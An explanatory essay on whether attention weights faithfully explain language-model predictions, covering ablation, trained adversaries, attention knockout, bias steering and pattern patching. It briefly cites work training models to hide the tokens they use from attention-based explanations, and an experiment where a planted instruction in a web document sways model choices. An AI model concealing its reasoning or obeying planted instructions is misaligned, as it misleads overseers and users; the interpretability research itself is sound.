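Even when one head's output changes, a transformer can give the same answer, because many heads work in parallel and later layers process their combined output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage by attending to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their average values reduced this ability by between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads reduced it by 97.1 per cent, while removing 443 of the remaining heads reduced it by only 2.9 per cent.

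Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found something similar in a small transformer that continues number sequences, some of them with corrupted entries. Ablating all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal when averaged over layers, though that average could hide a layer that matters. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a linear combination of a few other heads can often reconstruct a head's queries, keys and values in models such as Llama-3.1 8B. This overlap makes it plausible that other heads supply the same information. But a head with shifted attention may do more harm than a missing one, since it can pass on information from the wrong token.

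Later components can also reduce the effect of a change. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often appear to compensate, which is called self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this effect comes from components that were already opposing the disabled part. Suppose a signal adds 10 to an answer's score and a later component responds to it by subtracting 4. Removing the signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6, even though no component has switched on to compensate.

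Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to several levels between their values for a true statement and for its false counterpart, and measured how much 81 later components contributed. The contributions of 68 components changed in proportion to the signal from the neurons, and 52 of these opposed it. A component that switched on only after damage would not have changed proportionally. The components were selected for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion that opposes the signal may differ among other components. The experiment also changed neurons, not attention weights. But an attention head's output is added to the same running sum that later layers read, so the same cancellation could hide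 part of the effect of moving its attention.

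## Is it fair to change attention without retraining the model?

The tests described so far overwrite the attention weights of a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this treats the weights as independent settings, when the attention layer computes them from the hidden states. Training adjusts the encoder, attention layer and output layer together, so each depends on the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that separating the weights from the layer that computes them degrades the model. Overwriting the weights also removes the original reason for treating attention as an explanation, which is that the model learned to attend to those tokens.

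The objection applies most strongly to the adversarial search, which chooses new weights separately for each input. The search might put nearly all the weight on "was" in one review and on a comma in the next, and perhaps no single trained attention layer would do both. Jain and Wallace concede that their adversarial weights may be "scored as unlikely under the attention module parameters". They maintain that the alternatives are still evidence against using the original heatmap to explain a prediction.

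Unfamiliar attention weights are less of a problem for these classifiers than for transformers. The output layer averages the tokens' class scores using the new weights, so the result always lies between the lowest and highest score in the text. In a transformer, later layers process the altered mixture in more complicated ways, which makes it harder to separate the effect of moving attention from the network's response to an unusual input.

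Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests, all of which involve training new networks. They use the same kind of bidirectional LSTM and the same binary datasets as Jain and Wallace, except for the tweets, some of which were no longer available.

### Training with equal weights

The simplest test, which Vashishth and colleagues also ran, is to train the model with equal attention weights from the start. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so a task is poorly suited to studying attention if this model performs as well as one that learns its weights.

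The table shows their F1 scores. The last column comes from Tutek and Šnajder, who set the attention weights equal in already trained models of the same kind. The anaemia task is to tell chronic from acute anaemia in hospital discharge summaries.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, trained with equal weights | Loss | Loss when equal weights are imposed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
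| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |

Learned attention barely helps on AG News but makes a clear difference on the diabetes task. Based on these results, Wiegreffe and Pinter drop AG News and the newsgroup posts from their other tests and keep SST as a borderline case.

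The last column suggests that they were too quick to drop the newsgroup posts. A model trained with equal weights loses almost nothing on that task, but a finished model loses about 0.1 F1 when someone imposes equal weights on it. With dot-product attention, another common way of computing the relevance scores, Tutek and Šnajder found a loss of 0.352. The models in the two studies differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. As with IMDB in Vashishth and colleagues' experiments, the finished model depends on its attention weights even though a different model could do the task without them.

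The diabetes task shows how this can happen. Suppose a summary has 1,858 tokens, the average for this dataset. The word "diabetic" has a class score of 3, and every other token has a score of −1. If the model gives "diabetic" 0.9 of the attention, the weighted sum is 2.6 and the probability of diabetes is 0.93. With equal weights the sum is almost exactly −1, and the probability drops to 0.27. A model trained with equal weights can avoid this drop, for example if its encoder learns to copy the evidence from "diabetic" into many other hidden states.

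Experiments on transformers also show how far the rest of a network can adapt. In the retrieval task described earlier, a transformer with frozen random attention maps reached only 11 per cent accuracy. Dong and colleagues also trained a less restricted version, in which the parameters that turn hidden states into queries and keys stayed at their random starting values but the hidden states could change during training. This version reached 97 per cent, and some of its heads became induction heads. The other layers had evidently learned to produce hidden states that the untrained parameters could turn into useful attention weights.

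Xue and colleagues found something similar with a form of attention that doesn't compare pairs of tokens. A language model that used it in every layer performed no better than guessing on average, but models that alternated it with standard attention performed well. These results support the objection's premise that the parts of a trained network depend on one another.

Hassid and colleagues made transformers' attention constant and let only the new classifier adapt. Performance fell by a relative average of 8 per cent over six tasks. Better-performing models lost more, which suggests that they made more use of attention that responds to the input.

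### How much attention varies between training runs

An adversarial heatmap may look very different from the original, but heatmaps can also differ between ordinary training runs. To measure this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters, and compared the models' attention weights on the same inputs.

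The attention weights on SST sentences were surprisingly stable across seeds, but on the diabetes task, the weights for records without the diagnosis varied a great deal. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore consider it less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different adversarial weights for these records.

However, variation between seeds is also a reason to doubt the heatmap. If two ordinary training runs give the same prediction with different attention, then the same answer can come with very different heatmaps even when no one has searched for them. The heatmap from a single run is therefore not a reliable guide to which words in a record indicate the absence of diabetes.

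Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied this variation on many of the same datasets, using recurrent and convolutional models with ten seeds each. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important tokens differed between seeds. In one of their examples, two convolutional classifiers label a sentence correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words. Attention varied most on the diabetes data and relatively little on SST, which agrees with the eight-seed comparison. Runs with 100 seeds on some datasets gave similar results.

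Two other ways of scoring words, gradients and LIME, varied in much the same way. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of a text. So the instability seems to come at least partly from the models and not from attention in particular. Averaging a model's parameters over the course of training made its attention more consistent across seeds, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. *SEAT* (2022) also found that ordinary attention in recurrent models was unstable across seeds and proposed a more stable replacement.

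Attention in transformers also varies between training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style language models from scratch, using 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. They compared each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, using the cosine similarity of the attention weights on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity between copies because each head is compared with its best match.

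The middle layers were the least consistent, and longer prompts made the differences larger. The vectors passed between layers were more alike across copies than the attention heads were, but this comparison is only approximate because Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the vectors. Training with a standard method for keeping parameters small made attention in the deeper models considerably more consistent and hardly affected performance. Training choices therefore affect how reproducible a heatmap is, even when they make no visible difference to the model's output.

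Madhyastha and Jain ask whether an interpretation applies to one trained model or to a whole class of models. Comparing models trained with different random seeds can answer that, but it can't show whether a particular model's output depends on its own attention weights. Two models might attend to different words and each depend heavily on the words it attends to.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

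To answer their own objection properly, Wiegreffe and Pinter needed a trained model that made the original model's predictions with different attention. They trained one directly, and call it an adversary. For each input, its loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a stands for the adversary and b for the original, or base, model. The first term penalises any difference between the two predictions. The second rewards different attention, which it measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

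KL(αₐ ‖ α_b) = Σₜ αₐₜ ln(αₐₜ / α_bₜ)

Unlike the JSD, this divergence has no upper limit. If the adversary puts all its attention on a token that had a thousandth of the original attention, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9. With λ = 0.0008, one of the values used for IMDB, this lowers the loss by about 0.0055. Moving all the attention to that token therefore reduces the total loss as long as the predicted probability changes by less than about half a percentage point.

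The adversary differs from Jain and Wallace's search mainly in that one set of parameters has to work for every input. It learns from the training texts and then has to compute suitable weights for unseen test texts. Because its own attention layer produces these weights, the objection that no trained model would produce them does not apply.

The next table compares two kinds of imitator. The first had λ = 0, so it learned only to match the predictions. The second is the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention differed from the original by an average JSD of more than 0.4.

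| Dataset | JSD, predictions only | TVD, predictions only | JSD, adversary | TVD, adversary | F1, adversary | F1, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| Diabetes | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.831 |

On IMDB, the adversary's attention differed from the original model's by a JSD of 0.405, while its predictions differed by an average TVD of only 0.014. The imitator with no reward for different attention already had a TVD of 0.011, so moving the attention added only about 0.003. With a stronger reward (λ = 0.001), the JSD rose to 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, while the TVD was 0.022 and F1 was still 0.905.

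These results support Jain and Wallace more than the title *Attention is not not Explanation* might suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such adversaries exist for some classification tasks, and that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction. In slides for a talk on the paper, they explain that if predictions change quickly as attention moves away from the original, this supports using the weights as faithful explanations, and if predictions change slowly, it doesn't. On most of the datasets, predictions changed slowly at first.

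The diabetes model was harder to imitate. At λ = 0.001, the adversary reached a JSD of 0.646, but its TVD rose to 0.051 and its F1 fell to 0.690, slightly below the F1 of the model trained with equal weights. The average TVD also understates the difficulty because most test records are negative. For positive records alone, predictions changed much sooner as the attention moved. Shuffling the weights also had a large effect on positive records.

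However, the per-input search overstates how freely attention can move. For a similar change in prediction, it found weights further from the original than any trained adversary did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the impression this gives "a considerable exaggeration". Their example is a review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The per-input search put all the attention on a single arbitrary token, while the trained adversary had to spread it over several, each with a weight above 0.1. All the models gave this text a probability above 0.998 of being positive, and such confident predictions are easy cases for the search.

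*Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020), a short summary for a general audience, concludes that very different attention weights can be found but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. It warns against drawing one conclusion about all models, because the results varied by task and dataset.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and questioned its requirement that the adversary copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They believe this pushes the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. The low JSD of the imitators trained only on predictions is consistent with this. If Tutek and Šnajder are right, the experiment underestimates how differently an equally accurate model could attend. They also object that a high JSD doesn't show whether the new heatmap highlights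 irrelevant words or other words that are just as relevant.

For these reasons, they drew few conclusions from the experiment, but they found that one change in training made adversaries harder to produce. When the LSTM also had to guess masked words, which encourages each hidden state to retain information about its own word, moving attention generally changed predictions more. This agrees with their results for tying each hidden state to its word.

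A later replication suggests that the task matters as well. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained adversaries for seven classification datasets. The AG News adversary reached a JSD of 0.664 at a TVD of 0.009, as expected on a task where equal weights work almost as well as learned ones. The adversary for tweets about drug side effects reached a JSD of only 0.194, but its predictions hardly changed (a TVD of 0.001), so a stronger reward might have moved its attention further.

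Wen and colleagues also tried to train adversaries for question answering and for inference between two sentences, but could not get them to produce different attention. This fits the earlier finding that models for these tasks lose most of their accuracy when their attention weights are shuffled. The failure is weak evidence by itself, though, because they give no figures for these attempts, and a different λ or a longer training run might have succeeded.

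*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that models can be trained to give little attention to tokens that they still use.

### Using the weights to guide a simpler model

The remaining test measures whether attention weights are higher for informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained LSTM and imposed them on a much simpler network, both during training and afterwards. Like Jain and Wallace's averaging model, this network has no information about a word's neighbours. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should help the network classify the text.

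The table gives the simple network's F1 with four sets of weights. The adversarial weights come from adversaries trained with λ = 0.001.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

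The simple network scored higher with the original LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. On three of the four datasets, it also scored much higher with them than with the adversary's weights. On SST and IMDB, it scored lower with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. For comparison, a classifier that called every text positive would score about 0.67 on either dataset.

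Anaemia is the exception, since the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of these records are positive and that positive records tend to contain a few telling words, which an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversary's attention was also somewhat closer to the original than on the other datasets, with a JSD of about 0.58. A classifier that always answered "chronic" would score 0.78, so bad weights can't lower the score as much.

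They conclude that ordinary attention learns a meaningful relationship between words and labels, which an adversary can't easily reproduce. That seems right, although the simple network isn't as free of context as it appears, because the LSTM processes the whole text before it computes the weights. If a review contains both "great" and "dull", the LSTM can use the context to give one word more weight, and the simple network benefits from that weighting.

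The results are weaker evidence about faithfulness. The IMDB adversary's weights produced an F1 of 0.700 in the simple network but 0.905 in the adversary itself. The adversary probably attended to hidden states at uninformative words, where its encoder had stored information from the rest of the review. At the word "and", for example, the adversary can use that stored information, but the simple network has only the word itself. The adversary's weights could therefore accurately show which of its hidden states mattered without showing which words mattered.

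The original LSTM's weights, too, could highlight the most informative words without being faithful. The LSTM might have copied the same evidence to every position, in which case it would give the same answer with its attention elsewhere. A high score in this test shows that the weights contain useful information about the text, but someone reading the heatmap usually wants to know whether the model's prediction depended on those weights.

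### Two models with the same answers

Overwriting attention weights without retraining is a fair way to test whether this model's output depends on them, and the test requires leaving everything else unchanged. Training an adversary instead shows whether another model could give the same output with different attention weights, so the result of one test doesn't settle the other.

Suppose a text has two tokens. In model A, their class scores are 4 and 0 and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. In model B, both the scores and the weights are reversed. Both models have a weighted sum of 3.6, which gives a probability of 0.973. Their attention weights are quite different, with a JSD of 0.37, so model B would count as a successful adversary to model A. But swapping the two weights in either model lowers its probability to 0.599. Each model's attention weights therefore correctly show which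 hidden state it depends on, even though the other model reaches the same prediction from the other hidden state.

If all the tokens in a text have nearly the same class score, the prediction hardly depends on the attention weights, whether or not training could ever produce a model that attends elsewhere. In such cases, the objection that training is unlikely to produce the altered weights doesn't show that the heatmap explains the prediction. The objection is a better reply to the broader claim that attention is arbitrary and that training could just as easily have led the model to highlight any other words.

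Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that real adversaries resemble model B. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In ordinary LSTMs with the same type of attention, hidden states that received more attention also tended to be more informative about the output, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. In the adversaries, the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower, even though their attention had moved.

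They take this as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. It could equally mean that each network attends to the positions where its own hidden states contain the information, so different heatmaps can each be informative about a different network. However, their measure pools hidden states from many texts, and a prediction doesn't necessarily depend on an informative hidden state, because others may contain the same information. Shuffling the attention weights of both the original model and its adversary would be a more direct check.

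## How is the test carried out inside a transformer?

The recurrent classifiers have a single attention layer just before the output layer, so changing its weights doesn't affect the hidden states. A transformer has many attention layers, each with several heads. The smallest GPT-2, an early language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes a separate attention distribution for every token. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 14,400 distributions. The experimenter has to choose which ones to change and decide what should happen in later layers.

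### Where a head looks and what it copies

A transformer keeps one hidden state per token and updates it layer by layer. Each head turns the hidden states into queries, keys and values, using a separate learned matrix for each. For the token at position i, it computes

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores eᵢⱼ into the weights αᵢⱼ. The queries and keys determine where the head looks, and the value vectors determine what it copies from there. An experimenter can therefore overwrite the weights αᵢⱼ without touching the values.

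The layer then adds the results to the token's existing hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update is

new hᵢ = old hᵢ + Σ W zᵢ + mᵢ

The sum runs over the heads, each with its own output matrix W, and mᵢ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The term "old hᵢ" is the residual path, which carries the token's existing information past the heads. If an experimenter stops a head from attending to a word, the token still keeps any information about that word it received in earlier layers.

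### What stays fixed?

Suppose an experimenter changes one head's attention weights in layer 5. The text, the model's parameters and the hidden states entering layer 5 stay the same, but the hidden states leaving it change. Layer 6 computes its queries, keys and values from these changed states, so its attention weights change too, even though the experimenter didn't edit them directly.

Most experiments let the later layers recompute in this way, so the measured change in the prediction includes any later effects of the intervention, such as later heads amplifying or cancelling it. The experimenter can instead freeze some of the later computation by storing the attention weights or outputs of chosen later heads from an unmodified run and imposing them on the modified one. Imposing the outputs removes any effect that passes through those heads. Imposing only the weights stops the intervention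 from redirecting the heads' attention, but the intervention can still affect the prediction through their value vectors.

Recomputing better tests whether the model would have answered differently had it attended elsewhere, because the rest of the model runs as usual. Freezing is more useful for finding out through which parts of the model a change in attention affects the answer. In the recurrent classifiers, the choice hardly matters because only the output layer follows the attention layer.

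### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used attention knockout to study how language models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The method adds a mask to the relevance scores before the softmax:

ẽᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ

The experimenter sets Mᵢⱼ to minus infinity to block token i from attending to token j, and to 0 otherwise. Token j then gets a weight of zero, as in attention erasure. Language models already use such a mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones, so a knockout only adds entries to it.

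An edge is a pair of tokens in which one attends to the other. Geva and colleagues blocked the edges from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, in every head of several consecutive layers. They measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer, using only prompts the model completed correctly. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which applies knockout to models that take audio and text, also mainly uses examples the model solves reliably.

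If the blocked tokens had a total weight of m, the softmax multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − m). The table shows this for a head with relevance scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, and value vectors simplified to the single numbers 3, 0 and −1.

| Intervention | Attention weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Minus infinity on the first token | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50 |
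| First token's value set to zero | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Minus infinity on the third token | 0.89, 0.11, 0 | 2.67 |
| Bias of 2 on the third token | 0.49, 0.06, 0.45 | 1.01 |

Blocking the first token lowers the output by 2.8. Losing that token's contribution accounts for 2.4 of this, and the larger weights on the other two account for the remaining 0.4. Geva and colleagues mention a related method that sets value vectors to zero, and they say it has the same blocking effect. Both methods stop the head from copying the token's information, but zeroing the value doesn't redistribute the weight, so it shrinks the sum, an effect Serrano and Smith avoided by rescaling.

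A knockout also sets a token's attention weight to exactly zero, which the model can't do by itself. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the softmax always gives every permitted token some weight. Setting the weight to zero hardly matters for a token whose weight was already 0.001, but it could matter for one that normally gets most of the attention.

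### Adding a finite bias

A gentler method adds a finite number λ to the chosen tokens' relevance scores. This multiplies their exponentials by e^λ, and the softmax rescales the result. If the chosen tokens originally held a share m of the attention, they now hold

m̃ = m e^λ / (1 − m + m e^λ)

A bias of λ = 2 raises an attention share of 0.1 to 0.45, but a share of 0.001 only to 0.007. The same λ can therefore be a large intervention in one head and a negligible one in another, so experimenters should measure how much attention moved.

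*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* includes such a check. Its experiment adds a bias to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head. With a bias of 2, the average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens, which is surprisingly little. In a single head, a rise this small would mean that these tokens already held about four fifths of the attention. If they held less, later layers may have offset part of the bias when they recomputed their scores. The check didn't cover distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the experiment looked for effects on predictions.

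Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, add a bias to the attention scores of the image tokens that show the vehicle ahead, before the softmax. They cap the bias at 4, which multiplies the exponentials by at most about 55. They never apply it to the first four tokens of the input, because language models tend to give the first few tokens a lot of attention whatever they contain, and changing this pattern can destabilise the output.

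Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, adjust a head's output on a scale that includes knockout. If z is the head's normal output and z₀ is its output after a knockout, they use

z₀ + γ(z − z₀)

A γ of 0 gives the knockout, 1 gives the normal output, and higher values amplify the contribution of the chosen edges. Because the output is a weighted sum, changing γ is the same as multiplying the chosen weights by γ and leaving a total of 1 − γm for the other tokens. If the chosen tokens hold 0.4 of the attention and γ is 3, they get a weight of 1.2 and the others get −0.2 in total. Normal attention weights can't be negative, so strong amplification can produce outputs that no attention distribution could.

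### Attention patterns from another run

Pattern patching replaces a head's attention weights with those it computed on another input:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(other input) vⱼ(current input)

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) apply this test to multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a persuasive passage for a wrong option. They also run each question with a neutral sentence in place of the passage, then impose a head's attention pattern from the neutral run on the persuasive run, leaving the value vectors unchanged. In a separate test, they replace the head's whole output in the persuasive run with its output from the neutral run, which depends on both the attention weights and the values in that run. Comparing the two tests helps to show whether persuasion changes which tokens the head attends to or what it copies from them.

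The imposed weights are less artificial than shuffled ones because the same head computed them for a similar prompt, but the tokens in the two prompts have to correspond. For these questions, Sun and colleagues patch only the attention to the list of answer options, which is the same in both prompts, although the neutral sentence and the persuasive passage can differ in length. Anyone who copies only part of a distribution also has to decide whether to rescale it, because the combined weights may not add up to 1.

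Sun and colleagues use two further procedures to test whether a change in an early layer affects the answer by redirecting a later head's attention. They make the early change by copying an attention layer's output at the answer options from one prompt to another. The persuasive passage names the wrong answer in one prompt and uses a phrase such as "a person" in the other.

- In replay, they record the later head's attention pattern after the early change and impose it on a run without that change. If the answer changes in the same way, redirecting the head is enough to produce the effect.
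- In freezing, they make the early change but keep the later head's attention pattern as it was. If the effect disappears, it depended on redirecting the head.

Both procedures replace only the attention weights of the prompt's final token in the named heads. The value vectors come from the current run, and the model recomputes everything else.

The two procedures can give different answers about how much the attention pattern matters. Suppose a later head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and an early change shifts these to 0.2 and 0.8. The tokens' values are initially 2 and −2, and the early change also lowers the second to −3. The head's output is then as follows.

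| | Without the early change | With the early change |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention pattern | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Redirected attention pattern | −1.2 | −2.0 |

The early change lowers the output by 3.6 in total. Replay lowers it by 2.8, which is 78 per cent of the total. With freezing, a drop of 0.1 remains, which suggests that the pattern accounts for 97 per cent. The two percentages differ because the head shifts attention to a token whose value has also changed, and part of the drop occurs only when both changes happen together.

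### Routes through other tokens

Even if the answer position is blocked from attending to the question, information from the question can still reach it through other tokens. Suppose a prompt ends with "Is the cat asleep? Answer Yes or No:" and the model produces its answer at the final colon. In an early layer, the token "Answer" can attend to the question and copy information from it. In a later layer, the colon can attend to "Answer" and get that information without attending to the question.

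Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, where they test vision-language models. They block the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 text layers, and explain that this measures only what reading the question directly adds to the information arriving through relays. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the answer barely depends on the question.

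*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* calls the indirect paths between two tokens their "runway". In each layer, information can either stay at its current token or move to a later one. With three layers and two tokens in between, there are ten paths, of which three are direct. With 36 layers and ten tokens in between, there are about 13 billion, of which 36 are direct. Knocking out the direct edges leaves all the indirect paths open, though most of them may carry almost no information.

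*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a backup relay for image information. In one experiment, a knockout stopped certain heads at the final colon from attending to the image, but the vision-language model could still name a letter in it. Earlier tokens had already encoded the letter, and the colon got it from them. No other heads at the colon had taken over from the blocked ones.

Another of its tests stopped one prompt token and all later tokens from attending to the image. The model kept 32.6 per cent of its answers, because the earlier instruction tokens had also attended to the image. Blocking only the earlier text from the image left 99.3 per cent of the answers unchanged. Knocking out the route through the earlier text alone would therefore suggest that it was useless, even though it could supply about a third of the answers when the later tokens were blocked.

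One remedy is to block the relays as well. *Direct or Mediated?* separately blocks the prompt from the audio, the answer from the audio, and the answer from the prompt. *Back to the Question* (2026) compares blocking distracting images from the text alone with blocking them from every group of tokens, including other images. But wider knockouts disrupt more of the computation. Abhinandan and colleagues got less clean results when they also blocked the relay tokens, and they treat those results only as supporting evidence.

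Relays seem to matter little in the model that Khan, P and Shaik (2026) study in *Deneb-Vritra*. The model chooses among options that each have a name and a description, and it reads a score from a marker token in front of each option. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model's choice followed the name 66.9 per cent of the time. Blocking the descriptions from reading the names did not reduce this rate. That result alone can't rule out a relay, because the markers could still read the names directly. But blocking those direct reads in all 28 layers reduced the rate to about 4 per cent, so the other routes could not have carried much of the effect.

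### Controls

A knockout in one layer may have little effect because the information arrives in another. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in windows of 9 layers in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses windows of 3 layers and reports that its conclusions hold for other widths. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses both windows and knockouts of every layer. Khan and colleagues tested single layers, windows of four and all layers, and no single layer matched the effect of the best window. Narrow windows show more precisely where the model reads the information, but are more likely to miss an effect if the model reads it again in other layers.

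Blocking any edges might disturb the model, so researchers also block unrelated edges in the same layers. Abhinandan and colleagues block a random stretch of text of the same length. Khan and colleagues block the marker's edges to the question, to the other options and to the text under discussion. Floro and Benedetto ask models to choose between two people for a role connected with one person's culture, such as a talk on Feng Shui. They block attention from that person's identity to the cultural item, and then from the other person's identity to the same item.

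These controls are useful, but blocking the same number of tokens can remove a different amount of attention. Blocking tokens that hold 1 per cent of the attention barely changes the other weights, while blocking tokens that hold half of it doubles them. A stricter control would block unrelated tokens that hold about the same share of attention.

For each model, Floro and Benedetto also compare their two or three selected heads with 100 random draws of the same number of heads from the same layers. None of the draws had as large an effect. This is good evidence that the selected heads are unusual. But the result is partly expected, because they selected heads by their attention between identities and cultural items, and many random heads probably have little attention there. A component can also look important by chance, so Khan and colleagues select components on two sets of questions and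 test them on two others.

Finally, the code has to make only the intended change. Khan and colleagues checked that their modified attention code reproduced the original model's scores to within 0.00006 when they blocked nothing. Prasad and colleagues ran their driving model with a bias of zero and the same random seed. Changing the seed moved the predicted path by an average of 3.23 metres, compared with 0.107 metres for the bias.

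They also logged every attention computation that received the bias. The model generates an explanation before it plans a path, and the bias never changed the explanation. They found from the log that the bias had never reached the part of the model that generates the explanation, because that part used faster attention code without an explicit mask.

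## Does moving attention change what language models predict?

Moving attention can reverse a language model's answer, but it can also have no measurable effect. Two 2026 experiments came close to these extremes. Sun and colleagues redirected a single attention head and raised the probability of the correct answer by as much as 57 percentage points on average. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya shifted attention in every head of four models and found no consistent benefit.

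### Heads that copy the option they attend to

Sun and colleagues tested models on 489 factual multiple-choice questions, each with nine persuasive appeals for the same wrong option. When a model had answered correctly without persuasion, an appeal changed its answer to that wrong option in 30 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Sun and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by restoring one head's output at a time to what it was without the appeal. Only a few heads made much difference. In Llama-3 8B, restoring one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 points, while restoring the next most effective head raised it by 12.0. They call the most influential heads decision heads, and found one each in Llama-3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, and two in Qwen-3.

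They then used pattern patching to restore only the attention weights of these heads. The table shows the average rise in the correct answer's probability, in percentage points.

| Model | Layer and head | Attention pattern only | Whole output | Pattern's rise as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17, 24 | 42.1 | 47.3 | 89% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 29, 11 | 56.9 | 65.7 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 18, 19 | 27.1 | 36.4 | 74% |
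| Qwen-3 4B | 24, 29 | 19.9 | 28.4 | 70% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 24, 31 | 28.2 | 36.1 | 78% |

Restoring only the attention pattern therefore has most of the effect of restoring the head's whole output. The same was true when the models had to choose the best of four web documents, one of which contained a planted instruction to select it. In that task, restoring the pattern alone recovered 31.9 points in Llama-3, compared with 32.2 for the whole output, and 22.9 points in Gemma-3, compared with 27.6.

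These heads have so much influence because they copy the identity of whichever option they attend to. Sun and colleagues calculated the vector Llama-3's decision head would write if it attended to each option, and compared this with the vector it actually wrote when the model chose that option. The two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The head doesn't seem to evaluate the evidence for the option it copies.

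Sun and colleagues also moved the decision heads' attention to options they chose. They first found a single direction in the hidden states that largely determines how much attention an option attracts. They removed this direction from the heads' key vectors and added it back strongly at the last token of one option, leaving the query and value vectors unchanged. They did this for each of the four options in every prompt, so if the change had no effect, the model would pick the targeted option exactly 25 per cent of the time.

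At a strength of eight standard deviations, Llama-3 picked the target option 55.7 per cent of the time, Gemma-3 75.9 per cent, OLMo-2 87.7 per cent and Qwen-3 89.5 per cent (with both of its decision heads changed). Changing the keys in a random direction, or changing the values while keeping the attention weights fixed, left the rate at about 25 per cent. Eight standard deviations is far outside the normal range, so this experiment shows that attention can control the answer, but not how often it does. Pattern patching is better evidence of how often it does, because its weights are less artificial.

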